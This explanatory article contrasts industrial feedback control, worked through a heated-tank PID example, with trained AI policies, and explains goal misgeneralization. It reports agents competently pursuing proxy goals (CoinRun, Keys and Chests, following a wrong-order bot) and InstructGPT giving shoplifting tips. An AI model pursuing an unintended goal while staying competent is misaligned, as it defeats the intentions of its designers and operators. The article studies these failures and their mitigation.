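# Why industrial control engineers rarely worry about goal misgeneralization

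## How a feedback controller and a trained policy work

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system, in conditions that differ from its training, remains competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. AI safety researchers treat it as one of their central problems. Engineers who automate refineries, boilers and production lines hardly mention it, although their controllers also act on the physical world day and night, mostly without a person approving each action.

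The two fields build their systems in different ways, and a small example is enough to show how.

### A steam-heated tank

Steam heats water as it flows through a tank. Control engineers call the tank the plant, their word for any physical process under control. A sensor measures the water's temperature, and a person or a higher-level program supplies the setpoint, the desired temperature. The controller, nowadays a short piece of software, subtracts the measurement from the setpoint to get the error. It uses the error to compute a command for the actuator, here the valve that admits the steam. The valve changes the temperature, the sensor measures the result, and the controller repeats the calculation, often once a second.

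Three numbers describe this tank well enough for most purposes. Each extra 1% of valve opening eventually raises the temperature by 2 °C. The temperature does not change for the first minute after the valve moves. It then takes 10 minutes, which engineers call the time constant, to complete 63% of its eventual change. If the water enters at 20 °C, the tank settles at 70 °C with the valve 25% open and at 80 °C with it 30% open.

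An engineer who trusted those numbers could go from 70 to 80 °C without feedback by opening the valve 5 points further and waiting. But such numbers are never quite right. If each extra 1% actually gave 3 °C, the tank would end up at 85 °C. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) gives a similar example, in which the plant responds 50% more strongly than the model predicts. A command calculated in advance then misses by 50%, while a standard feedback controller ends with no error. Feedback also copes with unpredicted disturbances, such as a colder feed.

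The standard feedback rule in industry is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. The Taylor Instrument Company sold the first general-purpose version in 1939. In its usual form the valve command u depends on the error e like this:

u(t) = u₀ + K·e(t) + (K/τ_I)·∫e dt + K·τ_D·(de/dt)

The engineer chooses the gain K, the integral time τ_I and the derivative time τ_D. Skogestad recommends a tuning rule that gives these values from the three numbers that describe the plant. For tight control of this tank, the rule gives K = 2.5 (points of valve opening per °C of error) and τ_I = 8 minutes, with no derivative term.

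Now an operator moves the setpoint from 70 to 80 °C. The error jumps to 10 °C, and the proportional term at once opens the valve by 2.5 × 10 = 25 points, five times the change the tank will need in the end. That surplus is what makes the response quick. As the water warms and the error shrinks, the proportional term shrinks with it. On its own it would never finish the job: the valve has to stay 5 points further open to hold 80 °C, and a proportional term can supply those points only while some error remains. With this gain the tank would settle at about 78.3 °C. The integral term removes the remainder. It keeps adding to the command for as long as the error is positive, and it comes to rest only when the error is zero. A step-by-step calculation for this tank gives the following, with figures rounded:

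| Minutes after the change | Temperature (°C) | Proportional term (points) | Integral term (points) | Valve opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 75.1 | 12.3 | 5.5 | 42.8 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 80.8 | −2.0 | 6.1 | 29.1 |
| Eventually | 80.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 |

The tank overshoots by a little under 1 °C because the integral term has by then built up to more than the 5 points needed, and the term falls only while the tank is above the setpoint.

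The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. With a derivative time of 20 seconds, it would reduce the valve opening by about 4 points while the temperature is climbing at 5 °C a minute, which slows the rise. It also magnifies measurement noise. A sudden change of setpoint would make the term spike, so engineers usually calculate it from the measured temperature alone. In process plants, they mostly leave the term out.

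One reason such a simple rule can run a chemical plant is that most chemical processes operate close to a steady state, where a linear approximation is good enough, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains. The rule can do badly far from that state or when the equipment reaches its limits. If the valve is already fully open and the tank is still too cold, the integral term keeps growing even though the valve can't open any further, and the valve then stays open too long once the tank recovers. Engineers call this windup and add a few lines of logic to prevent it.

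### The layers above the loop

A plant has many such loops, and some get their setpoints from another PID loop. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the tank's temperature controller would send a setpoint for steam flow to a second, faster controller, which would move the valve. When the steam pressure drops, the flow controller opens the valve further before the water has time to cool.

Above the PID loops, some plants run model predictive control, or MPC. An MPC program contains a model of the plant. At each step it searches for the sequence of future moves with the lowest predicted cost, carries out only the first move, takes new measurements and searches again. A typical cost for the tank, added up over each step k of the next half hour, would be:

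J = Σ [ q·(T_k − T_set)² + r·(Δu_k)² ]

Here T_k is the predicted temperature and Δu_k is the change in the valve's position. The engineer chooses the weights q and r, which set the trade-off between temperature error and valve movement. The engineer also specifies limits directly, such as keeping the temperature below 90 °C, whereas PID control can respect such a limit only indirectly, through careful tuning. MPC is most useful where every input affects several outputs at once, as in a distillation column. Its weak point is that its performance relies heavily on the accuracy of the model, as *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) stresses.

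Setpoints such as the tank's 80 °C come from a layer of economic optimization above the control layer, which minimizes the cost of raw materials and energy minus the value of the products. Hotter water, for example, might speed up a reaction downstream, but it takes more steam. The calculation has to cover the whole site because, as AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* points out, the best way to run one unit is not necessarily the most profitable way to run the facility. According to Skogestad, most of industry doesn't use a program for this job. People do it, or engineers build the economics into the control layer. Operators oversee all the layers, change setpoints and take over a loop by hand when it performs poorly.

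Each layer has to respond more slowly than the one beneath it, or the two will interfere with each other. Skogestad's rule of thumb is at least four times slower, and preferably ten. The tank's loop responds within a minute or two, so a supervisor should act at intervals of several minutes.

Shutdown systems are separate from this hierarchy. A shutdown system for the tank would have its own sensor and its own way to cut off the steam, and it would act regardless of what the controllers were doing.

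### What industry relies on

The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) has an Industry Committee, whose members rated a list of control technologies in March 2018. Of the 77 members, 66 answered. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, published the results, of which these rows matter most here:

| Technology | High impact now | High impact expected |
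|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control (designed to tolerate a stated amount of model error) | 26% | 42% |
| Intelligent control (a loose term that usually covers neural networks and fuzzy logic) | 24% | 59% |
| Adaptive control (adjusts its own parameters while running) | 18% | 44% |

These are committee members' opinions about impact, not a count of controllers. People who join a committee meant to bring industry and researchers together are not a random sample of engineers. Samad and colleagues suspect that respondents had not heard of many successful applications. Reinforcement learning, the method behind many trained policies, had no separate row.

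The ranking is still believable, because other accounts agree with it. In *Control in the Process Industries* (2011), Craig, Aldrich and colleagues found that cascades of PID loops dominated most applications and that MPC was the most successful of the advanced methods. More recently, Skogestad reported that MPC is heavily used in refining and petrochemicals, while other process industries mostly build their advanced control from simple elements around PID. Skogestad is drawing on personal experience and arguing for more attention to those simple elements, but the 62% for MPC does not contradict the claim, because a technology can matter a great deal in two industries and be scarce elsewhere.

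The newer surveys do not repeat the question. The Industry Committee had grown to 117 members by January 2026, 63 of them in industry, but the newsletter that gave those figures lists no new poll among its several current projects (IFAC, 2026). The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reported a survey across several industries in which the share of organizations applying AI to automate and optimize their processes rose from 11% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Those uses could include anything from forecasting maintenance to controlling a valve with a neural network.

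The most detailed recent evidence comes from *How We Teach*, a late-2025 survey by Ford, Anastasio and colleagues that collected 88 responses about process control courses in the United States and Canada. The teachers ranked the design and tuning of PID loops first among the skills graduates need in industry, and expert systems and AI near the bottom. A panel of three experienced teachers expected AI to advise operators and predict maintenance needs, but not to operate inside the control loop. One reason they gave was that AI needs dense training data, while the events that matter in control are rare.

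In the same survey, Ford and colleagues asked which of these causes of poor performance the courses cover: inadequate models, poor tuning, noisy or drifting sensors, nonlinear plants, weak actuators, loops that interfere with one another, untrained operators and old hardware. Nearly every item describes a loop that does its intended job badly, and none describes a controller that does some other job well. This is a small clue to why control engineers rarely worry about goal misgeneralization, but the survey covered teachers, 58% of whom had no industrial experience of process control. A parallel survey of working engineers was due to run through the spring of 2026.

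### Training a policy

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. The PID formula fits this definition, but AI researchers mostly use the word for rules produced by training, usually neural networks. A policy for the tank might use the setpoint, the current temperature, the temperature a minute ago and the current valve position to choose a new valve position.

In reinforcement learning, the designers do not write that rule. They write a reward, a number that scores each step. For the tank it might be minus the squared error, less a small charge for steam. The network starts with random numbers inside it and controls the tank badly. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely, and the process repeats over thousands or millions of runs. The quantity that training pushes up is the average, over all those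 runs, of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The runs cover some range of setpoints, feed temperatures and disturbances. That range, together with how often each case comes up in it, is the training distribution.

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* notes that the common "model-free" kind of reinforcement learning needs no accurate process model once it is online, which makes it attractive to plants. The policy still has to learn from experience, and this normally comes from a simulator because few plant managers would let an untrained network practice on real steam valves.

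Imitation learning uses no reward. The designers collect demonstrations, for example a year of logs in which a skilled operator ran the tank by hand, and train the network to reproduce the operator's valve position from what the operator could see at the time. The logs record what the operator did but not why. They also contain few examples of the conditions a skilled operator avoids. If the network's small mistakes let the tank drift to 95 °C, a temperature the operator never allowed, no demonstration shows how to bring it back down.

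The tank's PID controller, without the derivative term, has two tuning numbers, and an engineer can explain what each one does. Even a small network with the four inputs above and two layers of 64 units has 4,545 parameters, few of which mean anything on their own. The more important difference is that an engineer wrote "setpoint minus measurement" into the PID rule, so the controller works toward a setpoint of 65 °C or 90 °C just as it does toward 80 °C, though its performance may vary. In MPC, a computer calculates each valve move, but an engineer still writes the objective function and the limits. Training instead selects a rule for its results on the training distribution, where quite different rules can produce the same results.

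Suppose the setpoint were 80 °C in every training run. A policy that compares the temperature with the setpoint would earn the same high reward as one that ignores the setpoint and always holds the water at 80 °C. If an operator later changes the setpoint to 70 °C, the first policy lets the tank cool, while the second keeps it at 80 °C. Varying the setpoint during training would give the two policies different rewards, but the designers would have to anticipate the problem.

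## What goal misgeneralization is and how it differs from other failures

The policy that holds the tank at 80 °C after an operator has asked for 70 °C still controls temperature well. If the feed water turns 5 °C colder, it opens the valve another 2.5 points and brings the tank back to 80 °C. Two papers from 2022 set out to define this combination of retained skill and wrong goal.

### The two definitions

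Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a failure of an agent (a system that acts in some environment) that reinforcement learning has trained on a reward R. It occurs if, under a distribution shift (a difference between the conditions of training and those of use), the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioral objective.

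Their formal version tries to pin down the word "appears". It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. Either the agent was pursuing a goal, or it was a "device", a rule that turns observations into actions without reference to any goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d)

Here R ranges over possible goals and d over possible devices. Each term is the probability of this trajectory given that goal or device, multiplied by a weight η for how plausible the goal or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward under the new conditions is low and p_agt is larger on average than p_dev.

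Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they generated in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was goal-directed for paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. In large environments the sums become intractable, and a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. In practice, researchers mostly judge goal-directedness by changing an agent's surroundings and watching what it does.

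*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. In the paper, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well, and its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behavior is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally.

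This definition covers cases that involve no reward, which the other definition leaves out. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When they asked for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering. It had picked up the goal of asking at least one question.

Shah and colleagues' definition is also stricter in one respect, because it requires the model to be capable of the intended task. For example, a tank policy that doesn't receive the setpoint as an input might hold 80 °C competently but score badly when the operator wants a different temperature. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, since no quick tuning could make the policy follow a setpoint it never receives.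 The stricter definition is probably more useful to an engineer, because a missing input needs a different repair from a misleading training set.

### CoinRun and two other experiments

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so memorizing a route would not have worked. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

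Counting how often this happens takes some care, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude script that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The agent missed about 41% of the coins (some because it died or got stuck), and most of its successes look like luck. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the 3.6-point gap to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Shah and colleagues reached the same finding by making the coin invisible, which hardly changed their agent's reward. The original agents did run past the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it, so they may have been weakly drawn to it.

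The agents might instead have learned "go right" or "go to the wall", since both fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, suggesting that it had learned to go right. The agent's critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different proxy. It gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its results, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered a request only after it had made a mistake. They concluded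 that the internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and more randomization reduced it further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. But the designers have to know what to vary, as they do with the tank's setpoint.

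Langosco and colleagues also built a game, Keys and Chests, in which the proxy was only a means to the goal. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, but collecting a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by hunting for keys. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

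Shah and colleagues came across their most striking case in an existing system. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an unknown order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far below a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A stuck agent incurs no penalties in this game, whereas the agent that competently pursued the wrong goal kept incurring them, and this difference is a large part of why AI safety researchers treat the two failures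 differently.

### Three ways to get the temperature wrong

The same distinction applies to the heated tank, with one more failure added.

Suppose maintenance staff move the temperature sensor further down the outlet pipe, so that it registers a change after four minutes instead of one. The PID tuning given earlier becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about three minutes. Because its readings are out of date, the controller keeps adding steam when the tank is already hot and cutting steam when the tank is already cold. The temperature swings more and more widely until the valve is moving from one end of its range to the other. This is a capability failure because the controller no longer acts competently toward any temperature.

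Now suppose the sensor is fine and the process needs 80 °C, but someone enters 85 °C as the setpoint. The controller holds 85 °C very accurately, exactly as its written objective requires. This is a specification error, and industry has plenty of real examples.

Goal misgeneralization can occur only in a trained policy, such as one that was usually trained to hold 80 °C and keeps holding 80 °C when given a setpoint of 70 °C.

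| Failure | What the tank does | Score on the written objective | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Swings ever more widely | Poor | Retune for the longer delay |
| Specification error | Holds 85 °C steadily | Excellent | Correct the setpoint |
| Goal misgeneralization | Holds 80 °C steadily when the setpoint is 70 °C | Poor | Vary the setpoint in training and train again |

The score column is based on a footnote in which Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a badly specified reward scores highly on that reward, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but not right more often.

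Telling goal misgeneralization from a specification error can require records that outsiders don't have. The language model InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed tips when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues leave open which kind of failure this was. They suggest that the training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first, and if they preferred the shoplifting tips, the feedback was wrong and this was a specification error.

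### Three necessary conditions

Three requirements follow from the definitions. If any of them is missing, the failure has to be of some other kind.

1. The system's objective comes out of training, and nobody has written it into the controller.
2. A proxy fits the training data as well as the intended goal does, or nearly as well.
3. The system's competence survives the shift.

In reinforcement learning, designers write the reward R, but the finished network does not use it when choosing an action. The network may therefore pursue a different objective, R′, which has to be inferred from its behavior. A PID controller's rule contains the written objective, so no other objective can replace it. If the temperature it controls is wrong, either the setpoint is wrong or the control is poor.

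R′ must be a proxy for R because the policy did well in training. It earned R while pursuing R′, so the two must have called for much the same actions there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a kind of converse. If two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge badly elsewhere, training can produce a highly capable agent with the wrong goal. The proof does not show that this is likely. Langosco and colleagues think the outcome depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, which affect which of several equally good solutions training tends to find. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives reward more often.

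An agent can learn an unintended goal even if that goal doesn't match the training rewards perfectly. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone when it could have been collecting apples, even though only apples had ever earned it rewards.

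If a policy does not stay competent in new conditions, the result is by definition a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues add that competence survives only if the training was varied enough, since otherwise networks tend to memorize sequences of actions. Varied training makes a policy more robust, and therefore more able to pursue a wrong goal in new conditions, unless the variation includes the feature that separates the goal from the proxy.

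Even together, the three conditions do not make the failure certain. They are useful mainly for ruling it out.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

The condition about proxies is the one that a different training method might remove. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared two training objectives in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

Training usually aims for the highest average reward over the training distribution. Suppose that the tank's setpoint is 80 °C in 99% of training runs and something else in the rest, and that each run's total reward lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always holds 80 °C loses nothing in the 99% and at most 1 per run in the rest, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues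 proved the general result. Let α be the share of training situations in which the proxy and the true goal diverge, and let ε be how far from the optimum training may stop. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after the distribution shifts. If the two goals diverge by at least C in a share β of the new situations, that policy falls short of the best true reward by more than β·C on average.

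The alternative uses regret, the difference between the best reward available in a situation θ and what the policy π earns there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected total reward, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. The training objective is now to minimize worst-case regret, which is the policy's regret in the situation where that regret is highest. One can picture an adversary choosing the situations. If the policy always holds 80 °C, the adversary offers only runs at other temperatures, so their rarity no longer hides the fault. A policy that can observe which situation it is in could in principle do the best thing in each, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every situation, including after the shift, so it cannot sacrifice more than ε of true reward to a proxy.

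It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizes reward, because some mazes have no solution. An adversary that minimized reward could offer only those mazes, and the policy would learn nothing. Their regret is zero, since no policy could do better.

The guarantee holds only if the designers can train in situations where the proxy and the goal diverge, and the reward is correct in those situations. The designers don't need to know in advance which situations these are. For a plant, this means the simulator must be able to produce the unusual case, and the reward must still be correct in it.

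Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on simulated mice in mazes. In one game the cheese was usually in the top left corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of revealing levels, such as those with the cheese away from the corner, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Mice trained this way misgeneralized in the corner and keys games until about 10% of levels were revealing, while 1% was enough to prevent it in the dish game. So the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun doesn't apply generally, and including a few unusual cases doesn't guarantee that misgeneralization will be avoided. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish game.

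The regret-based methods estimate the regret of each level and replay the levels where it is highest. In the corner game, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. The most flexible one, which also edits levels to make new ones, succeeded in all three games even when 1 in 100,000 levels was revealing, but only if the researchers supplied the exact best score for every level, which nobody has in a real problem. When the method had to estimate that score from the mouse's own best attempts, it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Mice that had practiced where keys were scarce rarely scored well by chance where chests were scarce, so the method underestimated the best score there and failed to pick out the levels that mattered. The theory rules out the failure, but current methods only make it less common.

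### What the word "goal" adds

A control engineer could fairly object that "it pursued the wrong goal" means no more than "it did the wrong thing", because any behavior maximizes some reward, even if it is just a reward for making exactly those movements.

Suppose one policy holds the tank at 80 °C and another has merely learned to leave the valve 30% open. Both give 80 °C as long as the water enters at 20 °C. If it enters at 15 °C, the fixed valve gives 75 °C, while the first policy opens the valve to 32.5% and restores 80 °C. By ascribing the goal of 80 °C to the first policy, we can predict its response to a disturbance that nobody has tried yet. Ascribing that goal to the fixed valve would be wrong, since it is a device in the sense of Langosco and colleagues. Their permeable wall was the same kind of test, because "go right" and "go to the wall" implied different behavior.

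*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence that such predictions work on a larger scale. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, and gave some of them a second target object in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in the training had rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. Yet when they gave each object a single score based on three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the object an agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Knowing only that an agent's behavior was wrong would not have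 been enough to predict these results, though they come from small networks in simple mazes, with one training run for each combination of targets.

We can know that an agent has a goal without knowing which one. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than color. That pattern would have led to the wrong prediction in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

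The word "goal" is useful only when it helps predict what a system will do. Shah and colleagues count an image classifier that labels an animal a wolf whenever there is snow in the picture as goal misgeneralization. Saying that the classifier relies on snow is just as informative as saying that its goal is to detect snow, because it takes no further steps that a goal could explain. A robot arm that reaches past obstacles for the wrong object is a better example, because a goal could explain how it moves.

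*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies the term "goal misgeneralization" even more broadly. Its agent learned to cross a small grid in which the lava and the target were always in the same places, and it got stuck when either one moved. Under both 2022 definitions, getting stuck is a capability failure. A designer who relied on the label could look for a hidden goal in a policy that had only learned to cross one grid.

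## A controller's objective is written down, and can be written wrongly

The objective of the tank's temperature controller is its setpoint, a number that an operator can read on the screen and change by typing another. An MPC objective is longer, but an engineer can still read its weights and limits in the configuration. Nobody has to infer the objective from the controller's behavior, as Langosco and colleagues had to with their agents. *Out of Control* (2025), a position paper on making AI systems pursue what people intend, recommends control theory's explicit objectives and models as a more rigorous way to design AI objectives.

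An explicit objective helps only if the controller pursues it and if it is what people wanted. Control theory has a short proof that covers the first condition but nothing comparable for the second. Most of the problems in this section arise when the second condition fails.

### Why the tank ends up at its setpoint

The integral term keeps moving the valve for as long as an error remains. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, turn this observation into a general proof. Assume that the valve command and the error eventually settle at constant values, u∞ and e∞. The derivative term is then zero, and the PID rule becomes

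u∞ = u₀ + K·e∞ + (K/τ_I)·∫e dt

Everything in this equation except the integral is constant, so the integral must settle at a finite value. But if the error stayed at a nonzero e∞, its integral would grow without limit, like e∞·t. So if a steady state exists, e∞ is zero and the measurement equals the setpoint there.

The argument doesn't depend on the tank's gain, delay or time constant, and the tank doesn't have to be linear or stay the same from year to year. A poor model affects how the temperature reaches the setpoint, but not where it settles. If each extra 1% of valve opening gives 3 °C instead of the 2 °C in the model, then when the setpoint changes from 70 to 80 °C, the temperature overshoots by about 3 °C instead of 1 °C. The valve comes to rest 3.3 points further open instead of 5, and the tank still ends up at 80 °C.

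*Integral Control of Linear Systems with Actuator Nonlinearities* (Logemann, Ryan and Townley, 1999) lists conditions under which an integral controller is certain to reach a constant setpoint. The plant must be stable by itself, more input must eventually mean more output, the integral gain must be small enough, and the setpoint must be feasible. The tank can violate any of the last three conditions. If an electrician wires the valve backward, the controller shuts off the steam when the water is cold. If the delay grows to four minutes, the existing gains are too high and the temperature swings. If someone asks for 15 °C when the feed water arrives at 20 °C, the valve closes completely and the tank stays at 20 °C while the integral term winds up. These failures are at least easy to notice, because the measurement on the screen doesn't match the setpoint.

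The proof matters in practice because many controllers have the structure it requires. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. At over 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, China, 98% of the controllers were PID or PI, which is PID without the derivative term. MPC has the same property only if the program corrects its model's predictions with the latest measurement, which industrial versions normally do. The trained policy that always holds the tank at 80 °C has no similar guarantee, because where it settles depends on what it learned in training.

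### Whether a thermostat has a goal

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether it makes sense to say that a thermostat "wants" a certain temperature, or that this controller "wants" 80 °C. The question matters for goal misgeneralization, because a system can have the wrong goal only if it has goals.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physics, assume it will function as its designer intended, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance, and holds that anything whose behavior it predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires. The method works on a thermostat, predicting that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough.

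One obvious objection is that the method also works on a lectern, if one supposes that the lectern wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that this supposed desire adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises the same objection with a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°, which could be described as having the goal of outputting 20°. It concludes that whether a system counts as an agent depends on principles the observer must supply, such as how useful the description is.

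Attributing beliefs and wants to a thermostat is not very useful. Dennett concedes that engineers can understand how it works without any talk of beliefs, and calls it about as "degenerate" a case as could hold our attention. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, justifies talk of an animal's wants partly by the lack of any single chemical mechanism behind all the different ways it seeks food. A thermostat has one mechanism, which an engineer can easily draw. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is an agent, because it does nothing with its setpoint except compare the temperature against it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is more permissive and argues that a theory of "as-if" agency should cover thermostats even if they lack whatever true agents have.

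Control theory has its own version of this dispute, in which one can calculate the answer. Designers of optimal controllers start from a cost function and derive the control rule from it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question of whether a given rule that stabilizes a linear plant is the best possible rule for some sensible cost function. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) explains that a sensible cost function here is one that penalizes the squares of the plant's deviations and of the actuator's use. Kalman found that only some stabilizing rules have such a cost function.

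The heated tank shows both cases, if we ignore its delay and the integral term. Let x be the number of degrees by which the tank is above its setpoint, and v the number of points by which the valve is open beyond the position that holds the setpoint. The tank then follows dx/dt = (−x + 2v)/10, and the proportional rule is v = −K·x. We want the q for which this rule minimizes

∫ (q·x² + v²) dt

Suppose the lowest possible cost from a deviation x onward is p·x². At each moment the best v minimizes the running cost plus the rate of change of p·x², which is q·x² + v² + 2p·x·(−x + 2v)/10. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = −0.2p·x, so K = 0.2p. The expression must equal zero at the optimum, and substituting this v gives q = K² + K. With the tank's gain of K = 2.5, q is 8.75. The proportional rule therefore behaves exactly as if it were minimizing a cost that nobody wrote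 down, in which a squared degree of error counts 8.75 times as much as a squared point of valve movement.

With K = −0.2, the rule opens the valve slightly when the tank is too hot. The tank still settles because its natural cooling outweighs the extra steam, but it settles more slowly than it would with no controller. Here q is −0.16, so the rule is optimal only for a cost function that rewards temperature error, which Kalman would not have accepted as a sensible goal.

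Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that any linear rule of this kind is optimal for some quadratic cost function, if the function may include a product of the plant's state and the control. For the tank, an easy choice is (v + K·x)², which is zero whenever the controller follows its own rule, so the objective only restates the controller's behavior, as in the lectern example.

Whether a thermostat has a goal matters little here. If a PI controller has no goal, it can't have a wrong one. If it has one, the goal that best predicts its behavior is the setpoint, which somebody wrote, and Kalman's cost for the proportional rule is lowest at the same temperature. Either way, the controller doesn't meet one of the three necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization, that the objective comes out of training. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure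 goal-directedness objectively, either from behavior or from a system's internal states. If that is correct, it is a serious problem for anyone studying trained policies, whose goals have to be inferred, but not for a control engineer, who can read the setpoint.

The other two conditions are less reassuring. A controller often stays competent when circumstances change, and it can depend on a proxy. Dennett points out that a thermostat's mechanism could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different devices. The number 80 in the program means 80 °C only because the controller is connected to a temperature sensor.

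### The measurement is a proxy

Suppose the tank's thermometer develops a fault and reads 5 °C low. The proof still holds, and the measurement settles at exactly 80 °C, but the water settles at 85 °C. With a purely proportional controller, the fault would have raised the water temperature by only 4.2 °C. Integral action raises it by the full 5 °C because it drives the measurement all the way to the setpoint, which is also why errors in the model don't change where the measurement settles.

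The temperature display looks normal. The only sign of the fault inside the loop is that the valve now rests 32.5% open instead of 30%, which an operator could easily attribute to colder feed water or weaker steam. From the outside, this closely resembles goal misgeneralization. The measured temperature matched the real one when the engineers commissioned the loop, but the two later diverged, and the controller kept accurately holding the measured one at the setpoint. This fault is easier to repair, though. A technician with a second thermometer can find it in a few minutes, and recalibration makes the controller right at every setpoint without retraining.

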